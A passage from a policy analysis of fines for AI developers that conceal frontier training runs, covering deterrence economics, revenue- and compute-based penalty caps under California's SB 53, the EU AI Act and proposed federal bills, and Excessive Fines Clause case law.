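SB 53 also penalizes developers for breaking their own safety frameworks or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and one of these violations might fit the case better. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would need to compare the company's written commitments with what its staff did, and the state says OpenAI has withheld that kind of detail. The rule against misleading the public has the good-faith exception and covers only some kinds of statement. The Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices in general, including those from before SB 53 took effect, so a prosecutor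 who could use either law might well prefer the older one, even with its smaller penalty.

No SB 53 penalty appears to have been reported in the law's first eleven months. That could mean that developers are complying, that the state has not found their violations, or that very little of what went wrong in 2026 violated the law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send lawmakers and the governor an annual anonymized report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.

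## How large must a fine be to deter a company worth hundreds of billions?

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. That is probably enough to make a company file a routine form, but far too little to make it report a training run it badly wants to hide. The fine needed to deter a company depends mainly on what it would gain by staying silent and how likely the government is to catch it. The company's total value matters less, although critics of small fines usually mention it first.

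### When does a fine deter?

Economists usually start from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice: people commit an offense when they expect to do better from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. The same reasoning gives a simple condition for a company. Let G be what the company gains by not reporting, p the detection probability (the chance that the government discovers the violation and punishes it), and L everything the company loses if that happens. A company that stays silent ends up, on average, with G − p × L. It does better by reporting when that figure is negative, which means that

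p × L > G, or L > G ÷ p.

If not reporting a training run is worth $500 million to a company and the chance of detection is 25 percent, the company's loss when caught has to exceed $2 billion to deter it. With a fine of $500 million, the company would come out $375 million ahead on average, because it would pay only one time in four.

The detection probability, p, is easy to overestimate because after finding a violation the government must still bring a case and win it. If it found 60 percent of hidden runs, brought a case over 60 percent of those and won 70 percent of its cases, p would be about 25 percent.

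L also includes losses other than the fine. If a court made the company give up its $500 million gain, a further penalty of $1.5 billion would bring the total to $2 billion. Lost customers and higher borrowing costs also count toward L, which reduces the fine the government needs, while slow proceedings increase it. If a company can earn 10 percent a year on its money and pays four years after the violation, a loss of about $2.9 billion is equivalent to $2 billion paid at once.

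The condition assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome. Becker showed that for such an offender, raising the probability of detection by a given percentage has the same effect as raising the punishment by the same percentage. Many judges have thought that certainty matters more than severity, but in Becker's model this is true only of offenders who like risk, and a large, profitable company probably doesn't. A start-up that will fail unless its next model succeeds, however, has little to lose from a gamble, so better detection might deter it more than a bigger fine would.

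### What would a developer gain by staying silent?

For most reports, a company that doesn't file saves only staff time, worth at most about $1 million a year under the BIS proposal. If the chance of detection were 25 percent, a loss of just over $4 million would deter it. A single quarterly notice would cost at most $250,000 to prepare, and an agency that already knows the company would almost certainly notice if one were missing. At a 90 percent chance of detection, a fine of about $280,000 would be enough. The state maximum of $1 million is therefore reasonable for ordinary lateness.

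A company gains much more from not reporting if it thinks a report would delay its model. A report could lead to awkward questions, a public dispute or an emergency order of the kind the FRONTIER Act would allow, although a reporting duty does not stop a run by itself. Suppose a developer expects its next model to bring in $250 million of profit a month, and expects a report to delay the release by two months. Not reporting is then worth up to $500 million, or less if customers would wait, since the company would earn most of the money later. A halt might also leave chips idle. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $144 million a month, although the company could often use it for other work.

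These figures assume that the delay is certain. If the developer thought there was a 10 percent chance that its report would lead to a $500 million delay, its expected gain from silence would be $50 million, and a loss of $200 million would deter it if the chance of detection were 25 percent. For a routine run, the chance of a delay is probably much lower. But the chance is highest for a run that has already produced alarming test results, which officials most need to know about. A fine large enough to make developers report an average run could therefore fail to make them report the runs that justify having the law.

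Secrecy also has commercial value, because a rival that learned a training run's size and timing, or how the company trained the model, might change its own plans or catch up sooner. The gain from not reporting a run therefore depends partly on whether the developer trusts the government to protect its report. Strong confidentiality rules and good computer security would reduce that gain, and so reduce the fine needed to deter companies from hiding runs. These protections seem a better response to worries about leaks than a low fine, which would also help companies with worse reasons for not reporting.

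### How much does better detection help?

The loss needed to deter a company falls quickly as detection improves. The table gives the break-even figure, G ÷ p, for a company that saves only paperwork, one that sees a small chance of a costly delay, and one that is certain of the delay.

| Gain from silence | 10% detection | 25% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (a year's paperwork) | $10 million | $4 million | $2 million | $1.1 million |
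| $50 million (a 10% chance of a $500 million delay) | $500 million | $200 million | $100 million | $56 million |
| $500 million (a certain delay) | $5 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $556 million |

Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 25 percent reduces the loss needed for deterrence by $3 billion in the last row, but by only $6 million in the first. Spending on detection therefore matters most for the runs that companies have the strongest reasons to hide. The government could improve detection through audits, chip records and informants.

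Better detection cannot make up for a fine that is smaller than the gain from the violation. Even if California caught every violation, a $1 million penalty would not deter a company that gained $50 million by not reporting. Becker noted that a government that wants to stop nearly all offenses must catch nearly every offender and impose a punishment greater than the gain.

A moderately large fine with a good chance of detection seems much more credible than an enormous fine with almost no spending on detection. In Becker's model, the enormous fine is the cheapest policy when offenders care only about the average outcome, because police and courts cost money while a fine moves money from the offender to the public. But Becker also suggested that judges and juries might be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A judge asked to impose $5 billion for one missing notice might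 well look for a reason not to, and the chance of a penalty would then fall further. The company would also have years to lobby for a smaller penalty.

### Does the company's value matter?

A fine can make a violation unprofitable without threatening a company's survival. Suppose two developers, one worth $5 billion and the other $500 billion, could each gain $10 million by hiding a training run, with a 25 percent chance of being caught. A fine just above $40 million should deter both, because the expected fine would exceed the gain, even though it is less than 0.01 percent of the larger company's value.

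Economists have asked much the same question about rich people. The standard rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, whoever the offender is. An offender who causes $1 million of harm and faces a 25 percent chance of punishment would owe $4 million if caught, and so would offend only if the offense was worth more than $1 million to them. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, showed that this rule and the rule of punishing "enough" to deter are both special cases of a more general rule that accounts for the cost of changing the punishment. Under the general rule, the right fine can be higher or lower than the damage.

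The harm-based rule works well when society would accept the conduct at the right price, as it might accept some pollution from a useful factory. It doesn't suit a failure to report a training run, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm done when officials don't know about a run. The law is also meant to stop developers from deciding for themselves that secrecy is worth more than the public's knowledge. For deliberate concealment, lawmakers should use the developer's gain as the starting point for the fine.

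The company's value still matters in some ways. A larger company usually stands to lose more sales if its model is late, so it may also gain more by not reporting. Lawmakers might use revenue or computing cost as a stand-in for a gain they can't measure, though this raises other problems. A large company's board may also never discuss a $1 million fine, even when complying would cost less, because the matter stays with a busy junior lawyer.

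A small company may be unable to pay a large fine. A start-up with $100 million left that is fined $2 billion will go bankrupt and pay about $100 million. If hiding a training run is worth $50 million and the chance of detection is 25 percent, the expected penalty is only $25 million, less than the company gains by hiding the run. For a company like that, better detection and court orders are more useful than a larger fine.

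Courts and agencies do not seem to have scaled penalties to company size. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) found no significant relationship between the size of a company and its legal penalties for environmental violations, and could explain very little of the variation in penalties. A company that can't predict its fine may have trouble taking it into account, which is an argument for publishing a clear schedule of fines.

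### Do fines change what companies do?

The best evidence from a single industry comes from paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills under 23 American regulators, using monthly reports of two common water pollutants from 1988 to 1996. They compared the chance of a violation after a fine with the chance their model predicted without it. One additional fine reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about 64 percent over the next year and about 27 percent the year after.

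Most of this effect came from the regulator's reputation. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they now believed the regulator was willing to punish violations. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal warnings or orders without a fine. If AI developers behave the same way, the first penalty under a reporting law could matter a great deal, and a state that never brings a case would lose most of the benefit of having fines.

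The size of a fine mattered much less than whether regulators imposed one. Raising a fine by 1 percent reduced violations by a further 0.11 percent, so doubling it would have reduced them by only about 7 percent, if the relationship held that far. This is consistent with the deterrence condition, because a first fine can sharply increase a company's estimate of p, while a somewhat larger fine changes only L. The study covers only fines of the size that regulators were imposing on mills, so it gives little guidance about AI developers whose gain from not reporting might be hundreds of times the fine.

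Unlike AI developers, the mills also had to report their emissions every month, and an inspector visited about once a year. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported higher emissions when an inspector was present, which would have suggested cheating at other times, and found no significant sign of it. They also noted that employees could go to prison for false reports. Their study therefore shows that fines can reduce pollution where reporting already works, but not that fines can make companies report in the first place. It also left out penalties for reporting errors.

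A broader review gives less support to fines used alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. It sorted the methods into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the methods used alone, only regulatory policy, such as regular inspections, significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

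The two results are fairly consistent. Regulators fined the paper mills on top of monthly reporting and regular inspections, so the mills faced a combination of measures. A law that relied on a large fine and provided no inspectors would be closer to the punitive sanctions for which the review found no significant effect.

The review by Schell-Busey and colleagues is a reason to doubt that fines are enough by themselves, but lawmakers can't use it to decide how large to make them. "Corporate crime" covers very different conduct, and Schell-Busey and colleagues complained that researchers define it inconsistently. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the review as diligent but pointed to the limits of the studies behind it. The research organization 3ie, which maps evidence on public policy, lists its confidence in the review as "Low".

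### Would a damaged reputation do the work instead?

If customers and investors punished a developer heavily for hiding a run, the government could set a smaller fine. Customers and investors do punish companies heavily for accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that federal authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value when the news came out.

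Karpoff and colleagues attributed about a quarter of that loss to the market correcting a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and 9 percent to expected legal penalties. The remaining two thirds, more than seven times the legal penalties, was lost reputation, meaning the sales the company would lose and the worse terms it would get from lenders and suppliers. The study covers only companies that the authorities caught, so it does not show how many others decided that the risk was worth taking.

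The accounting result probably does not carry over to AI reporting, because the victims are different. A company that lies in its accounts deceives the people who buy its shares and lend it money. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties imposed by British financial regulators and found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines. These losses occurred only where the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not where it had harmed third parties. In an earlier version of the paper (2011), they reported that share prices had, if anything, risen slightly after a fine for harm to third parties.

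Studies of pollution have found similar results. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, then applied it to newer cases, and found no significant reputational penalty either time.

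An unreported training run is closer to pollution than to accounting fraud. It harms officials and members of the public, who lose a warning, while customers may be pleased to get the model early. A VoxEU column about the British study concluded that penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties, and the same reasoning applies here. Government customers might stop trusting the developer, and investors might object if it had also hidden a serious legal risk from them, but lawmakers should still set the fine as if the developer's reputation would not suffer.

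Even a very large fine may not worry investors. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, settled with Facebook over violations of an earlier privacy order. The $5 billion penalty was the largest American privacy penalty and equaled about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. When newspapers reported on July 12 that the FTC had approved the deal, Facebook's shares rose about 1.8 percent, adding roughly $10 billion to the company's value.

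The share price reaction in July understates what the penalty cost Facebook. The company had told investors in April to expect a loss of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the price already reflected most of it, and the July news removed the risk of something worse. The share price is also no guide to whether the fine exceeded Facebook's gain from the violations. That question troubled Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, who objected that Facebook could pay and keep the business model that had led to the violations. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order as well, which Meta disputed.

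### Objections to heavy fines

Some critics argue that a fine turns a legal duty into a price. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this idea at ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late to collect their children. Late pickups roughly doubled at those six, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting seem to have decided they were now paying for the extra time.

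The same could happen with a small fine for AI reporting. A developer that has reported voluntarily because it thinks that is responsible might start to see a $1 million penalty as the cost of staying private. But the day-care fine was tiny compared with the convenience parents got for it, and the mills reacted to fines in the opposite way. The objection is therefore much weaker against fines that exceed the gain from not reporting than against small ones. Lawmakers can also make clear that paying the fine does not replace reporting, by keeping the report due after the company has paid and by letting a court order the company to file it.

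The complaint that shareholders pay for managers' decisions is harder to answer. Making shareholders bear the loss is not obviously unfair, since they benefit when a violation succeeds and can press the board for better controls. But the manager who makes the decision may face very different incentives. An executive might own 0.1 percent of the company and stand to receive a $5 million bonus if the model launches on time. A $2 billion fine would reduce the value of her shares by about $2 million. With a 25 percent chance of detection, her expected loss is $500,000, a tenth of the bonus. A fine large enough to deter the company is then far too small to deter her, and she may have left before the government discovers the violation.

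A founder who owned 10 percent would lose $200 million in the same case, so a corporate fine works better when the people in charge hold large stakes. When they hold small stakes, doubling the fine would be a crude way to reach one executive. The board could instead require executives to repay bonuses after a violation, and the law could hold whoever signs a report responsible for it.

Heavy fines can also make companies do more than the law requires. Paper mills have discharged about half as much organic waste as their permits allowed, and Shimshack and Ward found in a separate paper that stricter enforcement widens such margins. Leaving a margin can be rational because a mill can't control its discharges exactly and wants to stay within its permit in a bad month. This extra caution also makes the water cleaner. Some of the extra caution in AI reporting would be harmless too. For example,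 a developer might report a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, in case it had miscounted.

If a company feared a $2 billion fine for misjudging whether a malfunction was serious enough to report, its lawyers would report every malfunction, and a small government office might miss the important one. A developer might also abandon useful work near the reporting threshold, though that seems unlikely when reporting takes only an email. Lawmakers can avoid most of these problems by specifying how to count operations, setting small fines for honest mistakes that the company promptly corrects, and reserving the largest fines for deliberate concealment.

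## Should fines be flat or scaled to revenue, computing cost or gain?

A fine deters a developer when it exceeds the gain from not reporting a training run divided by the chance of detection. The government can rarely measure that gain, so lawmakers tend to set the maximum fine as a fixed sum or base it on the company's revenue or computing cost, which are easier to determine. For an established developer that deliberately hides a run, only a share of revenue gives a large enough maximum. A share of revenue doesn't work for a start-up with no sales, so the cost of the training run is a better basis in that case.

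### Four bases for a maximum fine

A flat cap sets the same maximum fine for every company. California's $1 million cap is the leading example. Everyone knows the limit in advance, and nobody has to estimate revenue, computing cost or gain. But the cap stays the same as companies grow, unless lawmakers raise it.

A revenue cap limits a fine to a percentage of the company's annual sales, which European laws call turnover. The leading example is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that broke the Act's rules intentionally or negligently, so a company that carelessly miscounted its operations could owe a fine. It can also fine a provider that gave it incorrect, incomplete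 or misleading information, or refused access to a model it wanted to evaluate. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, as archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer would have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. The bill priced the computing at average cloud rates at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid. These penalties applied only if the violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that only failed to file a document would usually have owed nothing under the formula. A reporting law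 could use the same formula, but it would have to drop the requirement of harm or imminent threat.

The last option is to set the fine at a multiple of the company's gain. The general federal fines statute uses twice the gain, and securities law lets the government seek up to three times the profit from insider trading. If the fine is m times the gain and p is the chance of being caught and punished, a violation is unprofitable on average when m is greater than 1 ÷ p, however large the gain. Twice the gain is therefore enough only if the government catches and punishes more than half of all violations. At a 25 percent chance, the multiple has to exceed four. This method suits insider trading because the profit can be calculated almost exactly from share prices. The gain from keeping a training run secret is harder to calculate because it has no published price.

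Export-control law bases fines on the value of the illegal transaction, but there is no transaction when a developer trains a model on its own chips.

### What would one developer owe?

Suppose a hypothetical developer with $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $178 million a day, hides a $1 billion training run. California's $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of its revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

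The table shows the maximum fine on each base and the chance of detection above which that fine would deter the developer. The developer again gains either $50 million or $500 million by not reporting.

| Base | Maximum fine | Detection needed if the gain is $50 million | Detection needed if the gain is $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cap of $1 million | $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
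| 10% of computing cost | $100 million | 50% | Cannot deter |
| 30% of computing cost | $300 million | 17% | Cannot deter |
| 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.95 billion | 3% | 26% |
| Twice the gain | $100 million or $1 billion | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the gain | $200 million or $2 billion | 25% | 25% |

The revenue cap is the strongest deterrent among the first four, but the table assumes that the authority imposes the maximum. If the developer expected to pay only half the maximum, the government would have to catch more than 51 percent of violations to deter one that would gain the developer $500 million. The cost formula is a weaker deterrent than its percentages suggest, since 10 percent of the cost of even a very expensive run is small compared with what a successful model could earn.

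### Has the EU fined an AI model provider?

The Commission has had the power to fine model providers since August 2, 2026, and does not appear to have used it by early December. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The AI Office uses such requests before it opens formal proceedings, so a fine within four months would have been very quick.

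Before its new powers took effect, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on large online platforms. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning that it would face consequences. A 3 percent ceiling deters a developer less if it expects its own government to put political pressure on the EU over the fine. An American regulator wouldn't face quite the same problem, though a large developer could still lobby hard at home.

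### Parents, start-ups and cheap chips

It is unclear whether the three percent in Article 101 applies to a provider's own turnover or to its whole group's, because the article refers to providers and "their" turnover without mentioning groups. If a parent company with $300 billion in revenue owns an AI unit with $100 million in sales, three percent of the group's revenue is $9 billion. Three percent of the unit's revenue is $3 million, so the €15 million alternative would apply. *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, by the law firm Freshfields, interprets the article as meaning group turnover. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) do not explain how to calculate turnover either. The Act's general penalty article uses the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law can include a parent company, and a provider could argue that the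 word was deliberately left out of Article 101.

The group reading seems better, because otherwise any large company could reduce its potential fines by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. An American statute should say that revenue includes affiliates, as the state laws already do when defining large developers. SB 1047 took a narrower approach, under which courts would have held affiliates jointly liable if they had arranged the corporate structure "purposely and unreasonably" to limit liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. That would not have covered a subsidiary that the parent had set up years earlier for ordinary business reasons.

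Basing the ceiling on group revenue can also set it far too high. If the parent mostly sells phones or groceries, its $9 billion maximum has little to do with what the AI unit did. The authority can fine well below the ceiling, which makes this less of a problem, but the company will find it harder to predict what it would pay.

For a start-up, a revenue-based maximum can be too low. A company that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing has no revenue to take 3 percent of. Its maximum under Article 101 would be €15 million, around 2 percent of the cost of a $1 billion run, while the 10 percent formula would give $100 million. The start-up might not have $100 million left, but investors who have paid for a run that large have a strong reason to keep the company alive. Fast growth causes a milder version of the same problem, because Article 101 uses the preceding year's revenue.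 If a developer's revenue rose from $20 billion to $65 billion, its maximum for a violation in the second year would be $600 million. The Commission would have to wait a year to use the higher figure, if the text allowed that at all.

A fine based on computing cost shrinks as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, with the chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical maximum, 10^26 operations on H100 chips cost about $140 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation would be $14 million. If better chips halved the price, the same run would cost $70 million. SB 1047 would not have covered the resulting model, though it would be no safer, because the bill applied to a newly trained model only if its computing cost more than $100 million. Lawmakers could fix this by setting a minimum sum or by charging a set amount per operation, which would not depend on the price of computing.

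The two sides could also dispute the cost. A $1 billion run might use 400 million chip-hours at $2.50 each. If the developer's expert put the average market price at $2 and the government's expert put it at $3, the maximum fine, at 10 percent of cost, would be $80 million or $120 million. They might also disagree about whether failed runs and earlier experiments count toward the computing "used to train" the model. SB 1047's use of market prices at least prevented a company that owned its chips, or rented them cheaply from a partner, from claiming a lower cost.

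These disputes seem easier to resolve than one over what a developer gained by hiding a run. Revenue is easier to establish because companies already keep audited accounts for other reasons, and few would understate their sales to investors to reduce a fine they might never owe.

### When the size of the run is the secret

If a reporting law bases penalties on computing cost, the developer may be hiding the number the government needs to calculate the penalty. A company that deletes its training logs could end up with a smaller fine than one that kept them.

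US penalties for unreported foreign bank accounts show the difficulty of scaling a fine to an amount the government may not know. Anyone in the US tax system with more than $10,000 in a foreign account must report it each year on a form known as the FBAR. The maximum civil penalty for a willful failure is $100,000 or half the balance on the reporting date, whichever is greater, for each account and each year. In January 2025, a federal appeals court reviewed about $12.6 million of these penalties in *United States v. Schwarzbaum*. Judge Marcus's opinion (2025) gives 2009 figures for two accounts that had each held about $4.3 million the year before. The government sought $2.25 million for one account, whose balance on the reporting date it knew, and $100,000 for the other because it did not know the balance.

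Lawmakers could avoid this result by letting a court estimate the run's cost from the chips the developer controlled. If a developer controlled 100,000 chips for 90 days and kept no usable logs, the court could presume that it used all of them the whole time. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $540 million, and 10 percent of that is $54 million. The developer could lower the figure by producing the records the government wanted. Flat and revenue-based caps do not need such a presumption, since neither depends on the size of the run.

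The bank account penalty is still a good argument against a flat cap. Marcus pointed out that if the penalty did not grow with the account, people would have more reason to hide larger accounts. The same is true of training runs, assuming that developers gain more by hiding bigger ones. Congress had some evidence that its earlier penalty, which was capped at $100,000 per account, was too weak. In 2002 the Treasury thought that fewer than 20 percent of the people who owed a report might be filing one. Congress removed the cap in 2004. Low detection probably also explains much of the poor compliance, so the Treasury's figure does not show that a bigger penalty would have been enough.

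### Would a court strike down a very large fine?

The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines", and *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) held that this ban, the Excessive Fines Clause, binds the states as well as the federal government. The leading case on when a fine is excessive concerns a failure to report. Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, although travelers must report anything above $10,000. The government tried to keep all of it. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held five to four that taking the full amount would be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of his offense. He had earned the money lawfully and was taking it abroad to repay a lawful debt. The majority thought he had caused little harm, since the government had lost only information.

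A developer would rely on that last point, since its training run would normally also be lawful and the government would have lost information about it. The government's best answer is that officials need the information to prepare for a dangerous system, so losing it could matter far more than losing track of one man's cash. The Court also noted that Bajakajian did not fit the class of people the law mainly targeted, such as money launderers and drug traffickers, whereas a frontier developer is exactly the kind of company a training-run law is meant to cover.

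Courts disagree about whether the clause covers the bank account penalties. The tax authorities sought $2,173,703 from Monica Toth for willfully failing to report an account for 2007. In 2022 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, held that the clause did not apply because the penalty compensated the government for losses and investigation costs. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in January 2023 (Shaw, *Supreme Court Declines to decide if FBAR Penalties Violate 8th Amendment*). Justice Gorsuch dissented.

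In Schwarzbaum's case the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, took the opposite view. It held that the clause applies because a penalty meant to deter is punishment. It then compared each penalty with the account behind it. The court struck out three $100,000 penalties for hiding a Swiss account that had never held more than $16,000, and upheld the rest, about $12.26 million. The penalty for 2007 was about 32 times the tax Schwarzbaum had underpaid, but this did not seem to trouble the court, because it measured the gravity of the offense by the money he had concealed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Excessiveness of CEO’s $2.3 Million Tax Penalty Must be Reviewed* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit has since sent another penalty, of $2.3 million, back to a lower court for the same review.

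Scaling fines to computing cost fits the Eleventh Circuit's approach well, because a larger hidden run is plausibly a more serious offense, just as a larger hidden account is. Scaling them to revenue fits less well. If two developers hide identical runs and one has a hundred times the sales, a pure percentage would make it pay a hundred times as much for the same conduct. The government could defend the difference as necessary for deterrence, but the constitutional test depends on the gravity of the offense, and a company's wealth alone does not make its offense graver. The cap itself would probably survive, since courts usually review the fine actually imposed.

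The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, objects to comparing the penalty with the hidden sum. In its brief challenging a $437,564 penalty on an account holder named Saydam, it argues against replacing the Supreme Court's test with "a mathematical comparison of fines to funds". The government still argues in that appeal that the clause does not apply to these penalties.

The Supreme Court may soon say more about how to measure the gravity of an offense under the Excessive Fines Clause. Alaska wants to confiscate a plane worth about $95,000 from Kenneth Jouppi, a pilot convicted over a six-pack of beer that a passenger was taking to a village where alcohol is banned. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court To Decide Standard For Analyzing Excessive Fines Clause Challenge* says the question is whether courts should look at the defendant's own wrongdoing or at the offense in the abstract.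 The Court scheduled the argument for December 1 (Chiem, 2026, *Justices May Reshape Forfeiture Law In Plane v. 6-Pack Case*) and will probably rule by July 2027.

The difference could be very large for AI. If courts judge the offense in the abstract, the government can justify almost any fine by pointing to the worst that a secret AI system might do. If they judge the particular violation, the government will have to explain why it was serious for this company to hide this run. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers are supporting the pilot (Curley, 2026, *Chamber Tells Justices Plane Forfeiture Should Be Blocked*).

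### Does the clause protect companies?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations. It left the question open in *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco Disposal* (1989) because it held that the clause does not limit punitive damages between private parties. Lower courts have generally applied the clause to companies. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit applied it to a medical practice but upheld about $1.18 million in penalties for false claims that had cost Medicare $755. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that the clause protects corporations.

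Lawmakers should assume that a developer can invoke the Excessive Fines Clause. They can improve the government's chances of defending a fine by explaining in the statute why officials need notice of a training run. Courts also compare a fine with the other penalties the legislature has allowed. A maximum civil fine of $1.95 billion would look odd next to a criminal fine of $200,000 for the same omission.

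### A high ceiling and a smaller fine

A law can use different bases for the maximum fine and the fine a company pays. The maximum should be easy to calculate before anyone has investigated much, and the actual fine should reflect what the company did.

For deliberate concealment, Congress could set the maximum fine at 3 percent of group revenue or 30 percent of the run's computing cost, whichever is greater. The illustrative developer would face up to $1.95 billion. A start-up with no revenue and the same $1 billion run would face up to $300 million. At a 25 percent chance of detection, that fine would deter the start-up from hiding the run if it stood to gain less than $75 million. To set a fine below the maximum, the court could start from the size of the run and its best estimate of the gain. It would not need an exact figure, and a developer that thought the estimate was too high would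 have a good reason to supply evidence.

A flat cap still makes sense for late forms and honest miscounts. The bank account law similarly caps penalties for violations that were not willful at $10,000. But a flat sum can be unfair when it is charged automatically. The government lost the $300,000 in penalties it sought over Schwarzbaum's smallest account because it demanded the $100,000 maximum every time, although the statute allowed less.

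## How are daily penalties counted, when do claims expire, and who decides them?

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets an ordinary maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and treats each day a violation continues as a separate violation. A developer that left a required report unfiled for 180 days could therefore owe up to $180 million. California's law has no daily count, so the same delay there would probably cost at most $1 million. Under the federal bill, the government could collect much less than $180 million, or nothing, if a court counts the violations differently or the claim has expired. It would also have to prove its case to a jury if the developer disputed the facts.

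### Two daily penalties in one bill

Section 4(j) of the bill applies the $1 million daily maximum to any violation of section 4, which contains most of the reporting duties. Section 5(p) applies the same maximum to very large developers that break the rules on outside verification, for instance by refusing the verifier access to records. A very large developer must also show the government the unredacted assessment on request, but section 5(p) sets no penalty for refusing, so the Attorney General could only seek an injunction.

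Registration violations have their own penalty. Under section 4(k)(6), a large developer owes $10,000 for each day it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The hypothetical developer with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount about every five seconds. After 180 days, it would owe $1.8 million.

The two clauses overlap because the registration duty is part of section 4. Read literally, section 4(j) would let the government seek up to $180 million for the same missing statement, perhaps on top of the $1.8 million. A developer would answer that a specific provision normally prevails over a general one, a principle the Supreme Court applied in *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012), and could add that the smaller penalty would have little purpose if the larger one were always available. The government could reply that the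 $10,000 is a fixed charge, while section 4(j) sets only a maximum, so the first could serve as a guaranteed minimum and the second could be kept for serious cases.

The developer probably has the better argument, since a modest charge makes sense for a lapse like a missing list of offices and owners. Congress could settle the question by adding "instead of" or "in addition to" the penalty in section 4(j). It still has time, because Rep. Trahan published only an outline of her revised bill on November 19 and had not released the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

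### How large are other daily fines?

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a minimum daily fine instead of a maximum. Their bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a federal testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused, or that deployed a model without complying, would be fined "not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation", according to the text on congress.wiki. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

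Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the amount as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful at the minimum fine of $1 million a day, since a full year of fines would total $365 million, about 0.6 percent of the hypothetical developer's revenue. The bill sets no upper limit, so a court could impose more, but not less, even if a company sent one file a day late. A fine that large would be hard to defend as proportionate to such a trivial lapse. The penalty clause also does not specify who would impose the fine or whether it is civil or criminal, which affects the standard of proof.

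The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the federal merger-notification law, has a much longer record of enforcement. Companies planning a large merger or share purchase must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. The duty resembles advance notice of a training run because officials need the information before the event. The maximum penalty, which rises with inflation, was $53,088 a day as of January 2025, so a 180-day violation would cost at most about $9.6 million.

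| Law or bill | Daily penalty | Total for 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, missing report | Up to $1 million | Up to $180 million |
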